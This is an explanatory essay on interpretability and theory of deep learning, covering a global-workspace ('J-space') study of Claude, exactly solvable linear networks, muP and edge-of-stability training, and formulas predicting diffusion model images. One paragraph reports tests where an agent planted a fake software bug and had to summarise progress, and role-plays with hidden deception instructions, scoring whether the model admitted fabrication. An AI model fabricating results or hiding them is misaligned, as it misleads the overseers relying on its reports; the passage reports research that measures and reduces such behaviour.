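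The researchers obtained a vector for each of many concepts without using the J-lens. For lightning, for example, they recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component made up only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance. They then asked Sonnet to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and swapped its choice for another using either the J-space component or the remainder, scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers 59% of the time with the J-space component and 5% with the remainder. The rate for the remainder fell to zero when they held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values, so that later layers could not restore the new item to the J-space. For questions with an unstated step, the rates were 61% with the J-space component and 28%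 with the remainder, and holding the J-lens amounts fixed reduced the latter to 6%.

The network's weights supported the same conclusion. In the middle of the network, the layers of ordinary units amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the output directions of individual units no more than random ones. A few attention heads specialised in copying J-lens vectors from one token to another. The researchers found no heads as distinctive for a rotated set of vectors with the same angles between them.

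Disabling the copying heads, about 1% of the heads in the middle layers, made the model worse at reporting an added concept. The researchers added the concept's J-lens vector to the user's message and asked the model what thought it detected. The model named the concept 54% of the time with the copying heads intact and 9% of the time with them disabled. Disabling the same number of random heads did not lower the rate.

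These comparisons rule out the shared stream alone as an explanation of the results. They are less convincing against the possibility that the measured amplification follows from how the J-lens is defined. A J-lens vector is, by definition, a direction in which a push has a large average effect on the output. Since the push reaches the output through the later layers, we should expect those layers to respond strongly to it. A rotated vector has no such relation to the output, so comparing the two doesn't rule out this explanation. However, the definition is the same at every layer, and in the first third of the network J-lens vectors were amplified no more than random directions. That counts against the explanation, unless the J-lens fails in early layers, which Gurnee and colleagues accept is possible.

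The J-space's small capacity is also partly a matter of definition, since it includes only sums of a few vectors. A better test used lists of up to 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared in the J-lens lists at any comma, however long the word list became, and only one or two appeared in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet, presumably because it was representing the category and not remembering 80 words. The blogger thezvi, in *No Space Like J-Space*, reports a related point from Dehaene that 25 active vectors may amount to only about six distinct concepts because of overlap.

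### Whether the theory explains anything

A theory borrowed from another field adds something if it predicts results that a plainer description would not, and those predictions depend on the theory's distinctive claims. Here, the plainer description is that some directions in a model's activations make it more likely to output certain words.

That description is enough for the experiments on verbal report, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on words. Some of the findings on reasoning did not require the theory either. Li and colleagues had already read an unstated step from a model's middle layers and changed the model's answer by altering that step. They used the logit lens, a simpler tool that applies the output weights directly to earlier layers.

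*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, an essay in Erik Hoel's newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, is harsher and calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". The essay argues that the main difficulty with experiments on language models is controlling for rival interpretations, and that none of the study's controls addresses the fundamental problem with the J-space method.

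This criticism seems too strong when applied to particular experiments. For example, the model could have continued the Spanish passage in French after the swap, which would have contradicted the claim about routine processing. The criticism is stronger against the account as a whole. When the number swaps failed, Gurnee and colleagues could suggest either that the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or that the J-lens had the wrong vectors for them. They also propose that one could define a task as automatic if it does not need the J-space. Under that definition, no experiment could show that an automatic task needs it. They acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

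Still, the theory suggested some tests that the plainer description would not have. Psychologists sometimes look for conscious processing by asking people to *avoid* a word that something has brought to mind. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. If the "France" vector only made the model more likely to say "France", removing it should have made that answer less common. Removing it from the later middle layers did this. But removing it from the earlier middle layers barely affected naming, and made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Apparently the model needs the representation to suppress the word. The theory gives a reason to expect this, but not the difference between layers.

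The test for ignition gave more ambiguous results. The researchers blended the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions and put the blends into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the activations changed gradually as the proportions varied, but from about 38% of the way through the network, they switched abruptly from one country to the other. The test did not use the J-lens, but it placed the start of the workspace at about the same depth. However, Janiak and colleagues also found sharp boundaries between regions of activations in middle layers, and a network might need to settle on one interpretation whether or not it has a workspace. Repeating the test on untrained and partly trained networks would help, especially because Gurnee and colleagues do not know when in training the structure emerges.

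Their most ambitious prediction was that training a model to say something different when interrupted would also change what it does when uninterrupted. This should follow if the model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to speak. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted partway through a task. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had planted a fake software bug and had to summarise its progress. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. In role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered a similar score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing such vectors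 reversed only part of that improvement and also worsened the original model's score.

This is good evidence that speech and silent reasoning share representations. It is weaker evidence for global workspace theory, because the prediction does not depend on specialised processes competing for access to a limited workspace. Gurnee and colleagues did not show that Claude has separate processes of that kind, or find out what causes a representation to enter the J-space. Broadcast in the brain is also thought to rely on signals that loop back to earlier areas, whereas in Claude it happens in a single pass through the layers. The theory therefore explains the role of these representations better than the mechanism behind them. Gurnee and colleagues also relate their results to rival theories of consciousness, so the evidence does not clearly favour this one.

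The theory has been a useful source of experiments, partly because its developers took part. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the study, while the report was still being revised, partly in response to their queries. Their commentary marks the passages on findings that arrived after their first draft.

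On consciousness, Gurnee and colleagues claim only that Claude has some of the functions associated with conscious access in people, such as making information available for report and reasoning. They take no position on whether it has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has such experience.

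## Networks whose training can be solved exactly

Given their doubts about compressing trained networks, Lillicrap and Kording advise researchers to study the objective, the learning rule and the architecture. The code that specifies these is far shorter than the list of the network's weights, and a researcher who understands them can adapt them to a new task. The weights alone are of little use beyond the original task. They give neuroscientists similar advice, because a person's DNA holds at most about six billion bits, many of them redundant, so the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be far easier to state than its eventual connections.

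In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a short and rather cryptic manuscript, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) reply that understanding a network's code does not mean understanding the network. Programmers can trace how a mistake in ordinary code affects the rest of the program, but when they choose a poor architecture for a network, they often can't say what harm it does or why. Ierusalem and Senin also doubt that code is intelligible because it is short, since we would understand 10,000 lines of code better than 1,000 weights. As a test, they suggest that people who understood networks could hear that the best model for a task has 100 layers and answer that 101 would be better.

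The test is strange, but the reply is right that the training code alone can't tell us what a network has learned. The same code can produce a network that adds or one that translates, depending on the data. To close that gap, a theory would have to derive what the network will learn, and when, from the code and the data. Researchers have had such a theory since 2013 for one very simple kind of network.

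### A network that learns one pattern at a time

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies deep linear networks, whose units add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total unchanged. Without a step such as replacing negative totals with zero, two layers of weights can't compute anything that one layer couldn't. Training is still complicated, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other.

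Suppose the input names a living thing and the output lists its properties, such as "can move" or "has feathers". More properties separate animals from plants than separate birds from fish. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into patterns like these and gives each a strength, s. A pattern is stronger if more things and more properties follow it.

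Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are "whitened" (uncorrelated and equally variable), that the starting weights line up with the patterns, and that each training step is tiny. The patterns then don't interfere with one another. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights that one pattern has in the two layers,

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. The product a = w₁w₂ is the strength that the network has given the pattern so far. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

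τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is small, fastest when a is half of s, and slow again as a approaches s. Dividing both sides by a(s − a) and integrating from a starting value a₀ gives an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)]

The network has half learned the pattern when a = s/2, which happens at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, the network takes about 1.04τ to half learn a pattern of strength 4 and about 3.45τ to half learn one of strength 1. When it has half learned the stronger pattern, it has learned less than 1% of the weaker one.

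If these are the only two patterns, the total squared error starts at about 17. It falls to 1.1 by 1.31τ, when the strong pattern is 90% complete, but only to 0.8 by 2.35τ, when the weak one reaches 10%. The error therefore drops steeply, plateaus and then drops again, although the learning rule never changes. The second layer causes this. With a single layer of weights, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and the network would half learn every pattern at the same time, after about 0.69τ.

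Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 items, whose 1,000 properties came from a branching tree like a family tree of species. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely, with some delay because the patterns competed. Networks with a non-linear step did too, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

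### What the linear network explains

The formula explains why a network can improve suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress, and why it often learns broad distinctions before fine ones. The review *Neural networks* (2023) notes that psychologists have long used non-linear networks to model how infants' concepts develop. According to Saxe and colleagues, linear networks are enough to reproduce some of that development qualitatively.

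The theory also predicted that, with suitable starting weights, a very deep linear network would need only a limited number of extra training steps compared with a shallow one. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, and the training time levelled off with depth as predicted. With the usual random starting weights, it kept growing. Random weights that only rotate a layer's activations avoided this problem, because they did not amplify a few directions and shrink the rest.

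For this kind of network, we can work out from the code and the data what the network will learn. It learns the patterns in the data at their correct strengths, or only the strongest patterns if the middle layer is too small to hold them all. This answers Ierusalem and Senin's objection, but only for a very limited network. Its outputs are weighted sums of its inputs, so it could not learn XOR, which a network with a few non-linear units can compute. It also learns only correlations between inputs and outputs from the data, and nobody has a similarly complete summary of what matters in a collection of text. Saxe and colleagues expected their solutions to describe some non-linear networks early in training and become inaccurate later.

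### The learning mechanics programme

In April 2026, fourteen researchers argued that results like this one are the beginnings of a general theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call it learning mechanics. Forces move an object through space, and in a similar way the slope of the error moves a network through the space of possible weights. Researchers know the equations of this motion and can measure every quantity in them, so Simon and colleagues think that the obstacle is complexity and not a lack of information. They offer five lines of evidence:

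| Line of evidence | Example from neural networks | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that can be solved exactly | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
| Simple empirical laws | Error falls as a power of computing power, data or network size | Kepler's laws |
| Theories of hyperparameters (settings that people choose before training) | How the learning rate should change with width | The Reynolds number, which predicts when a flow becomes turbulent |
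| Universal behaviour | Different networks learn similar representations | Different materials behave alike near a phase change |

These lines of evidence vary in strength. The power laws are accurate, but no theory can reliably predict their exponents from the data and the architecture. Whether two networks have similar representations depends a good deal on how researchers measure similarity, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge.

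Another of their examples comes closer to a law in Hempel's sense. In the linear network above, w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training. Researchers later traced this to a symmetry in which doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Many non-linear networks have similar symmetries, and each keeps some quantity constant if the training steps are small enough. This holds for any data, so it is much more like the law about heated gases than a list of one network's weights.

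Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for a finished theory. It should be fundamental, starting from the basic description of training, and mathematical, making exact statements about quantities. It should be predictive, so that simple experiments can test it, and comprehensive, covering the training process, the representations and the final weights together. It should be intuitive, and it should be useful, for instance by reducing trial and error in choosing hyperparameters and supporting work on AI safety. It should also be humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working.

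The sixth and seventh requirements are probably the most important for judging the programme. A theory that is exact only for unrealistic networks can easily meet the first three. Humility also addresses the problem that users of idealised accounts of networks often don't know where the idealisation fails. Simon and colleagues expect the mature theory to break down for many small or hand-crafted networks, yet much of their evidence comes from small or simplified ones, which creates some tension in the programme. Physicists did learn about larger atoms from hydrogen, but they had to check which lessons carried over.

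### Lazy and rich training

In a very wide network, theorists can often ignore individual units and describe only the population, for example by the share of units that have each combination of weights. Lillicrap and Kording warned against comparing brains to gases in this way, because gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The limit of infinite width partly answers this warning for artificial networks. A network can sometimes also be summarized by the few dimensions its activity occupies. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* describes a linear network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions.

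Wide networks can train in two different ways, depending on how their output is scaled. Suppose 10,000 units each contribute an amount of about 1, positive or negative at random. The total is typically about 100, the square root of 10,000, so dividing it by 100 seems natural. Training can then raise the output by 1 by raising each unit's contribution by only 0.01. If the total is divided by 10,000 instead, each contribution has to rise by 1 for the same increase.

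In the first case, which researchers call lazy training, the network's output changes a great deal while its weights and internal activations hardly change. It behaves like its own linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Theorists can solve the training of this approximation exactly using the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. They can also use the kernel to predict accurately how well the approximation will do on new data. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) showed that almost any model can train lazily if its output starts near zero and is then scaled up enough, so lazy training does not require a very wide network.

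In the second case, rich training, the activations change and groups of units specialise. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 units learns to imitate one with three. With a small output scale, the 200 units' weights grew and gathered around the directions the three units used. With a scale 300 times larger, the weights barely moved, though the error still fell. Simon and colleagues compare the small changes to stretching a material elastically and the large ones to deforming it permanently.

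A lazy network may do its task well, but its activations are nearly the same as before training, so methods that explain a network through its activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, should find much the same things in it as in a random network. What it has learned is spread over tiny changes in all its weights. Large models do learn features, and lazy theory tends to overestimate how much data real networks need. But Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model, is close to lazy. If so, comparing activations before and after fine-tuning might miss much of what the model learned from it.

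### Moving a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The theory of rich training has already had a practical use in choosing the learning rate, η, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training takes too long if the rate is too low and fails if it is too high. Trying many values on a very large model would cost too much, and the best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. For one image classifier in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate changed about tenfold as the layers widened from 256 units to 8,192.

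The paper uses scaling rules called the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which are designed to make each layer's activations change by a similar amount per step at any width. Adam, a popular training method, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If these changes line up with the inputs, a unit with m times as many inputs gets m times the total change. For weights between hidden layers, μP therefore divides the learning rate by m. If the best rate is 0.0032 with 256 units, it should be 0.0001 with 8,192, which is 32 times as many. The rules for the first and last layers are different.

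The researchers tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model's results were better than those published for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. Developers of several openly documented language models have since used versions of μP.

This success is better established than its explanation. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines transfer to mean that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero as the width grows, and notes that earlier arguments for it were heuristic. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof covers linear networks.

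*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that updates line up with the inputs much better than the weights do. In language models with up to a billion parameters, the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. It can fail when the number of examples averaged in each step is large relative to the network's width. After the early period, a wide network needs updates as large, relative to its weights, as a narrow one does, and μP makes them too small.

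Kosson and colleagues found that weight decay corrects this. Later in training, the size of an update relative to the weights is roughly proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the amount of weight decay. In the version that works best in practice, λ is multiplied by m whenever μP divides η by m. This keeps ηλ the same, which cancels μP's adjustment. On this account, μP mostly gives wide networks a gentler start. Kosson and colleagues got much of the same benefit from a stronger "warm-up", a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also describes recent research which found that the transfer works mainly early in training and that weight decay must be changed for it to last longer.

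So engineers got a good rule from a theory that was probably wrong about why the rule works. This somewhat resembles the case of the pizza network whose logits fit the clock formula. Kosson and colleagues still think that learning rates transfer because representations change at a similar rate at every width, as μP intended. Their result therefore corrects the theory without overturning it, but it shows that a theory's usefulness and accurate predictions are not enough to establish that it explains training.

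### Gradient descent at the edge of stability

Simon and colleagues' best example from realistic networks concerns gradient descent, the basic training method. At each step it moves the weights w a distance η down the slope of the loss L:

w_new = w − η∇L(w)

If the loss is L = ½Sx², where S is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01 and S = 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so x changes sign at each step but approaches the minimum at 0. With S = 210, the multiplier is −1.1, so x goes from 1 to −1.1 to 1.21 and keeps growing in magnitude. Gradient descent is stable only if S is below 2/η, which is 200 here.

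Successful training does not always stay below that limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained an image-recognition transformer with η = 0.01. The sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction, rose to the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to swing back and forth, and the loss went up. Then the sharpness dropped and the swings shrank. This cycle repeated, but the loss still fell over the long run.

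The drop in sharpness comes from a term that the usual analysis leaves out. Let the weights swing by an amount x along direction u around their average position w̄. The slope they encounter is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄)

Over many swings, the middle term averages to zero because x is positive as often as negative. The last term doesn't, because x² is never negative. The swings therefore push the weights towards places where the sharpness is lower. Averaging gives a smooth path, which Cohen and colleagues call the central flow:

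dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of x². While training would otherwise increase the sharpness, σ² takes exactly the value that keeps it at 2/η:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

The learning rate thus limits the curvature of the regions where the network can settle. Cohen and colleagues found that the formula accurately predicted the size of the swings, and that the flow stayed close to the real path of the weights, while a version without the sharpness term drifted away. A fuller version of the theory covers swings in several directions at once and some training methods that adapt their own step sizes. The derivation is informal, but the predictions are precise and hold for practical architectures.

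The theory assumes that every step uses all the training data, whereas developers normally use a small random batch at each step. It also doesn't explain why sharpness rises, or how limiting it affects the features a network learns. The flow equation explains the path training takes, but finding where that path ends still requires calculating the slopes of the actual network's loss along the way.

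### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues think people can study a network in at least three ways. Learning mechanics is the physics of networks, mechanistic interpretability is the biology, because it looks for parts and what they do, and the psychology is the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals. They compare these roughly to Marr's three levels, but the comparison doesn't work very well, because Marr's levels all concern a finished device, such as the calculator that adds two prices, while most of learning mechanics concerns how training produces the network. Their comparison between training and evolution is better. A biologist can describe an organ without knowing how it evolved, but evolution helps explain why the animal has it.

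Simon and colleagues expect the theory of training and interpretability research to help each other. The theory could show when interpretability researchers can safely assume, as they often do, that features are directions or that a skill is located in particular components. In return, interpretability researchers find things for the theory to explain, such as the waves in the adding networks.

Simon and colleagues also respond to sceptics who say that if a theory existed, decades of research would already have found it. They answer that large, successful networks are recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. That is a reason not to give up, but not much evidence that a theory exists. Other sceptics object that solvable networks are far too simple to explain language models. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories are already useful, for example in setting learning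 rates. This is a better reply, although Kosson and colleagues' results show that a partial theory can be useful even when its explanation of why it works is wrong.

Other sceptics say that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues think human experts will more likely work with AI on the theory for some time. They offer no evidence for this forecast, but they argue separately that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory that people can follow.

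The most serious objection is that a theory of weights and slopes is too far from a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues largely concede this. They say learning mechanics is the furthest of the three from psychology and too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they rely on interpretability to connect the two. That connection is mostly missing because researchers haven't yet agreed on a mathematical definition of a feature.

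The sceptics seem to be right that a theory of training can't explain what a particular model is doing now. Gradient descent reaches the edge of stability in very different networks, so knowing that a network trained there isn't enough to determine whether it refuses a request because of the topic or the wording. The results that apply most widely are the least informative about any one network's abilities. But a theory of training can explain why a network learned one thing before another, or why it stopped improving for a while, which a complete circuit diagram of the finished network would not explain.

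A theory can also get closer to meaning if it includes the data. The strongest pattern in the linear network's training data separates animals from plants, so the theory predicts that the network will learn this distinction first. This supports another group of sceptics, who say that we need a theory of data rather than of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that we need both, which seems right. The data are the harder part, because nobody knows how to list the patterns in ordinary text. Image generators may be easier, as researchers have used training images and a few assumptions about model design to predict much of what some diffusion models produce.

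## An equation that predicts a diffusion model's images

Simon and colleagues collect theories that mostly predict coarse quantities, such as a network's average error. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived a formula that predicts the individual pictures a simple image generator will make. The formula has no learned weights and does not refer to any of the network's parts.

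A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. During training, a program adds noise to each training image, and the network learns to guess the clean image (or, equivalently, the noise). To generate a new image, the program gives the network pure noise. The first guess is a blur, because almost any image could be under the noise. The program therefore moves the noisy image only slightly towards the guess, runs the network on the result, and repeats this until no noise is left. In the version that Kamb and Ganguli studied, only the starting noise is random, so it determines the final image.

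### Why a perfect denoiser would only copy

Suppose that y is a training image plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The guess with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of all the training images:

best guess = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights add up to 1, and wᵢ is the probability that y came from image xᵢ. (In the published version, the image also shrinks towards zero as the noise grows, which changes the formula only slightly.)

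When there is a lot of noise, many images have similar weights. But once one image has a larger weight than the others, the next step moves y towards that image, which increases its weight further. By the end, y is a copy of that image. A network that did its training task perfectly could therefore generate only training images. Real diffusion models usually generate new images, so they must do the task imperfectly. The puzzle is why their errors produce sensible new images instead of bad copies.

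### The best denoiser under two constraints

Kamb and Ganguli start from the design of convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filter at every position. This design suggests two constraints. The first is locality, which means that the network's guess for a pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around that pixel. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

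They then worked out the best denoiser that obeys both constraints. It has the same form as before, but with patches instead of whole images:

guess for pixel i = sum over all training patches p of w_p × c_p

w_p ∝ exp(−‖yᵢ − p‖² / 2σ²)

Here yᵢ is the noisy patch around pixel i, c_p is the central pixel of p, and the weights again add up to 1. The sum includes every patch of the right size from anywhere in any training image.

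The formula could only produce shifted copies of training images if it used equivariance alone. Locality alone would allow different parts of a new image to come from different training images, but each part would have to keep its original position. Combining the two produces what Kamb and Ganguli call a patch mosaic, in which a patch from any position in any training image can appear anywhere.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black (−1) and one all white (1), and patches of 3×3 pixels. If the nine noisy values around a pixel add up to 1.8, the patch's squared distance from white is 7.2 less than its squared distance from black. With σ = 2, white is then about 2.5 times as likely as black, and the guess for the central pixel is a light grey of 0.42. With σ = 1, white is about 37 times as likely, and the guess is 0.95.

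A distant pixel has a different patch and may turn black. In the finished image, each pixel must match the majority colour in its 3×3 patch. A vertical white stripe two pixels wide on a black background meets this condition, since six of the nine pixels in each white pixel's patch are white, but a stripe one pixel wide does not. The perfect denoiser could make only two images from this training set, but the number the local one can make grows exponentially with the image's size.

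Real networks usually surround an image with zeros, so a patch that overlaps the edge reveals its position. The full theory accounts for this by comparing edge patches only with training patches that overlap the edge in the same way.

### How closely the predictions matched

The theory needs a patch size for each denoising step. Kamb and Ganguli could not derive it, so they compared the formula's outputs with the trained network's at each step and chose the size that gave the closest match. The patches were large at first and shrank to 3×3 by the end.

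The researchers tested two kinds of network without attention layers. In the ResNet, an output pixel can depend on a region of at most 17×17 pixels. The UNet shrinks the image and expands it again, so an output pixel can depend on the whole image. They gave each network and the formula the same 100 samples of starting noise and calculated r², roughly the share of the variation between pixels that the formula's prediction accounts for. The table gives the median r² for each network.

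| Training images | Network | Local formula | Perfect denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| | UNet | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| | UNet | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Varied photographs (CIFAR10) | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| | UNet | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| | UNet | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The comparison with the perfect denoiser matters because small pictures of clothing look much alike, so even a copied training image can resemble the network's output. The result for CIFAR10 is more impressive because copying does badly there. These figures come from runs with 150 denoising steps. With 20 steps, the match was often worse (0.82 instead of 0.90 for the UNet on CIFAR10, for example), and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

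The formula also predicted the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same faulty garments from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether one part of the image becomes a trouser leg cannot depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere.

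One entry in the table, the UNet trained on faces, needed a different version of the theory. A formula with locality but without equivariance predicted its images better (0.90 against 0.85). Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, so position is useful, and the UNet can determine it because it has access to the image's edges. The ResNet can't do this near the middle of the image, and its faces were less well formed.

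The match was weaker for a UNet with attention layers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image. On CIFAR10, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. The network often seemed to turn the formula's incoherent mosaic into a recognisable object against a smoother background. In a 2025 talk, Kamb and Ganguli showed one of the network's images, a three-eyed dog whose eyes lined up with features in the formula's version.

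### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Kamb and Ganguli assume locality and measure its extent in the trained network. Their theory doesn't explain why the UNet relies on small patches when it could use the whole image. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that this locality comes from the training images. They point out that diffusion transformers also generate new images, even though they have no built-in locality.

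They measured how much changing each input pixel affects each output pixel. On CIFAR10, a UNet and a diffusion transformer had similar patterns of sensitivity, concentrated near the output pixel. On centred faces, the pattern varied from pixel to pixel and could link distant places, such as the two eyes.

They explain these patterns with the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that can only take weighted sums of its inputs. The filter splits images into patterns of pixels that vary together and keeps a share of each:

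share kept = λ² / (λ² + σ²)

where λ² is the pattern's variance in the training images. If σ² is 1, the filter keeps 90% of a pattern with variance 9 but only 20% of one with variance 0.25. In varied photographs, the strongest patterns are broad and smooth because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the filter estimates each pixel mostly from its neighbours. As σ approaches zero, it keeps nearly all of every pattern, and each pixel comes to depend only on itself. This accounts for the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure.

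Lukoianov and colleagues then added a letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR10 image, always in the same place, and trained a new UNet. At low noise levels, the network's sensitivity took the shape of the W, which convolution alone could not have produced.

Finally, they put patches derived from the data into a formula much like Kamb and Ganguli's and compared its predictions with a trained UNet's images. Average r² on CIFAR10 was 0.59 for the new formula, 0.41 for the Wiener filter and 0.30 for Kamb and Ganguli's. On faces, the figures were 0.90, 0.82 and 0.80.

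The 0.30 is far below the 0.90 that Kamb and Ganguli reported for their own UNet on CIFAR10. The two studies used different networks and numbers of steps, and may have calculated r² differently, so comparing formulas within a study is safer than comparing them across the two. In the later study, the perfect denoiser scored −0.55 on CIFAR10, and the best formula scored well below the 0.85 of a second UNet trained from a different random start.

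The experiment with the W shows that the data affect locality, but it kept the network's design fixed, so the design could matter too. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) varied the design instead, training slightly different UNets on the same 1,000 faces. The standard UNet, which shrinks the image three times, made new, fairly realistic faces. A version that shrinks it four times, so that each output pixel depends on a larger region, mostly copied training images, while one that shrinks it twice made badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels (the filters in each layer) blurred the faces, even though each pixel could still depend on the same region.

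Levine and Weiss conclude that new images come from an interaction between the model's design and its training data. They prove a simple case for a denoiser restricted to weighted sums, which learns only the average image and how pairs of pixels vary together. It will therefore generate the same images from any two training sets that share those statistics. They also find that splitting images into patches was not enough to make another simple denoiser produce good new faces.

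These results do not directly contradict Lukoianov and colleagues, who were mainly explaining why networks are local, whereas Levine and Weiss were explaining why networks make new images. Copying is also unusually easy with only 1,000 training images. Kamb and Ganguli's own results contain evidence that both the training data and the network's design have an influence. The same UNet design treated positions roughly alike on CIFAR10 but not on faces, and on the same faces, the UNet used position while the ResNet did not.

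In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues still deny that locality comes from the network's design, but accept that the design influences image quality. They say its "primary role is to capture locality patterns inherent in the data". That seems reasonable for a UNet, but less so for the ResNet, whose 17×17 limit applies regardless of the data. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026), a paper on training methods, also attributes locality to the data and uses masking during training to weaken accidental correlations between pixels.

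Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, showed that the rival formulas are similar. All average training images or patches, but they differ in which pixels they compare, how they combine the results and which training images they include. One bases its patches on the sensitivity of a trained network, another on the design of convolutional networks and a third on correlations in the data. When Niedoba and colleagues replaced the sharp-edged patches with gradual weights and adjusted these to fit a trained network, all three became more accurate.

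But when the weights are fitted to the network, the formula would match the network's locality whether the design or the data caused it, so a better match can't show which did. Experiments that change the data or the design separately, such as those with the W and the 1,000 faces, are much better evidence of the cause.

### What the formula explains

Kamb and Ganguli describe their theory as "completely mechanistically interpretable". This is true of the formula, since anyone can trace a predicted pixel back to the training patches that contributed to it. But they did not find the formula's steps inside the network. A trained network presumably doesn't search through a list of training patches, and the formula cannot predict what would happen if someone disabled one of the network's units. The theory would not count as mechanistic interpretability under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition,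 because it doesn't describe the network's own steps within each round of denoising.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability more broadly, as whether people can understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. This includes characterising how the outputs depend on the inputs, which the formula does well for simple convolutional networks without describing their inner workings.

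In Marr's terms, the theory belongs mainly to the computational level. It specifies the problem that the network approximately solves, which is to remove noise as well as possible with limited information. It describes that problem better than the training objective does, since the objective would lead us to expect copies of the training images. The dispute about locality is over why the network solves this problem, which a computational-level explanation should also cover.

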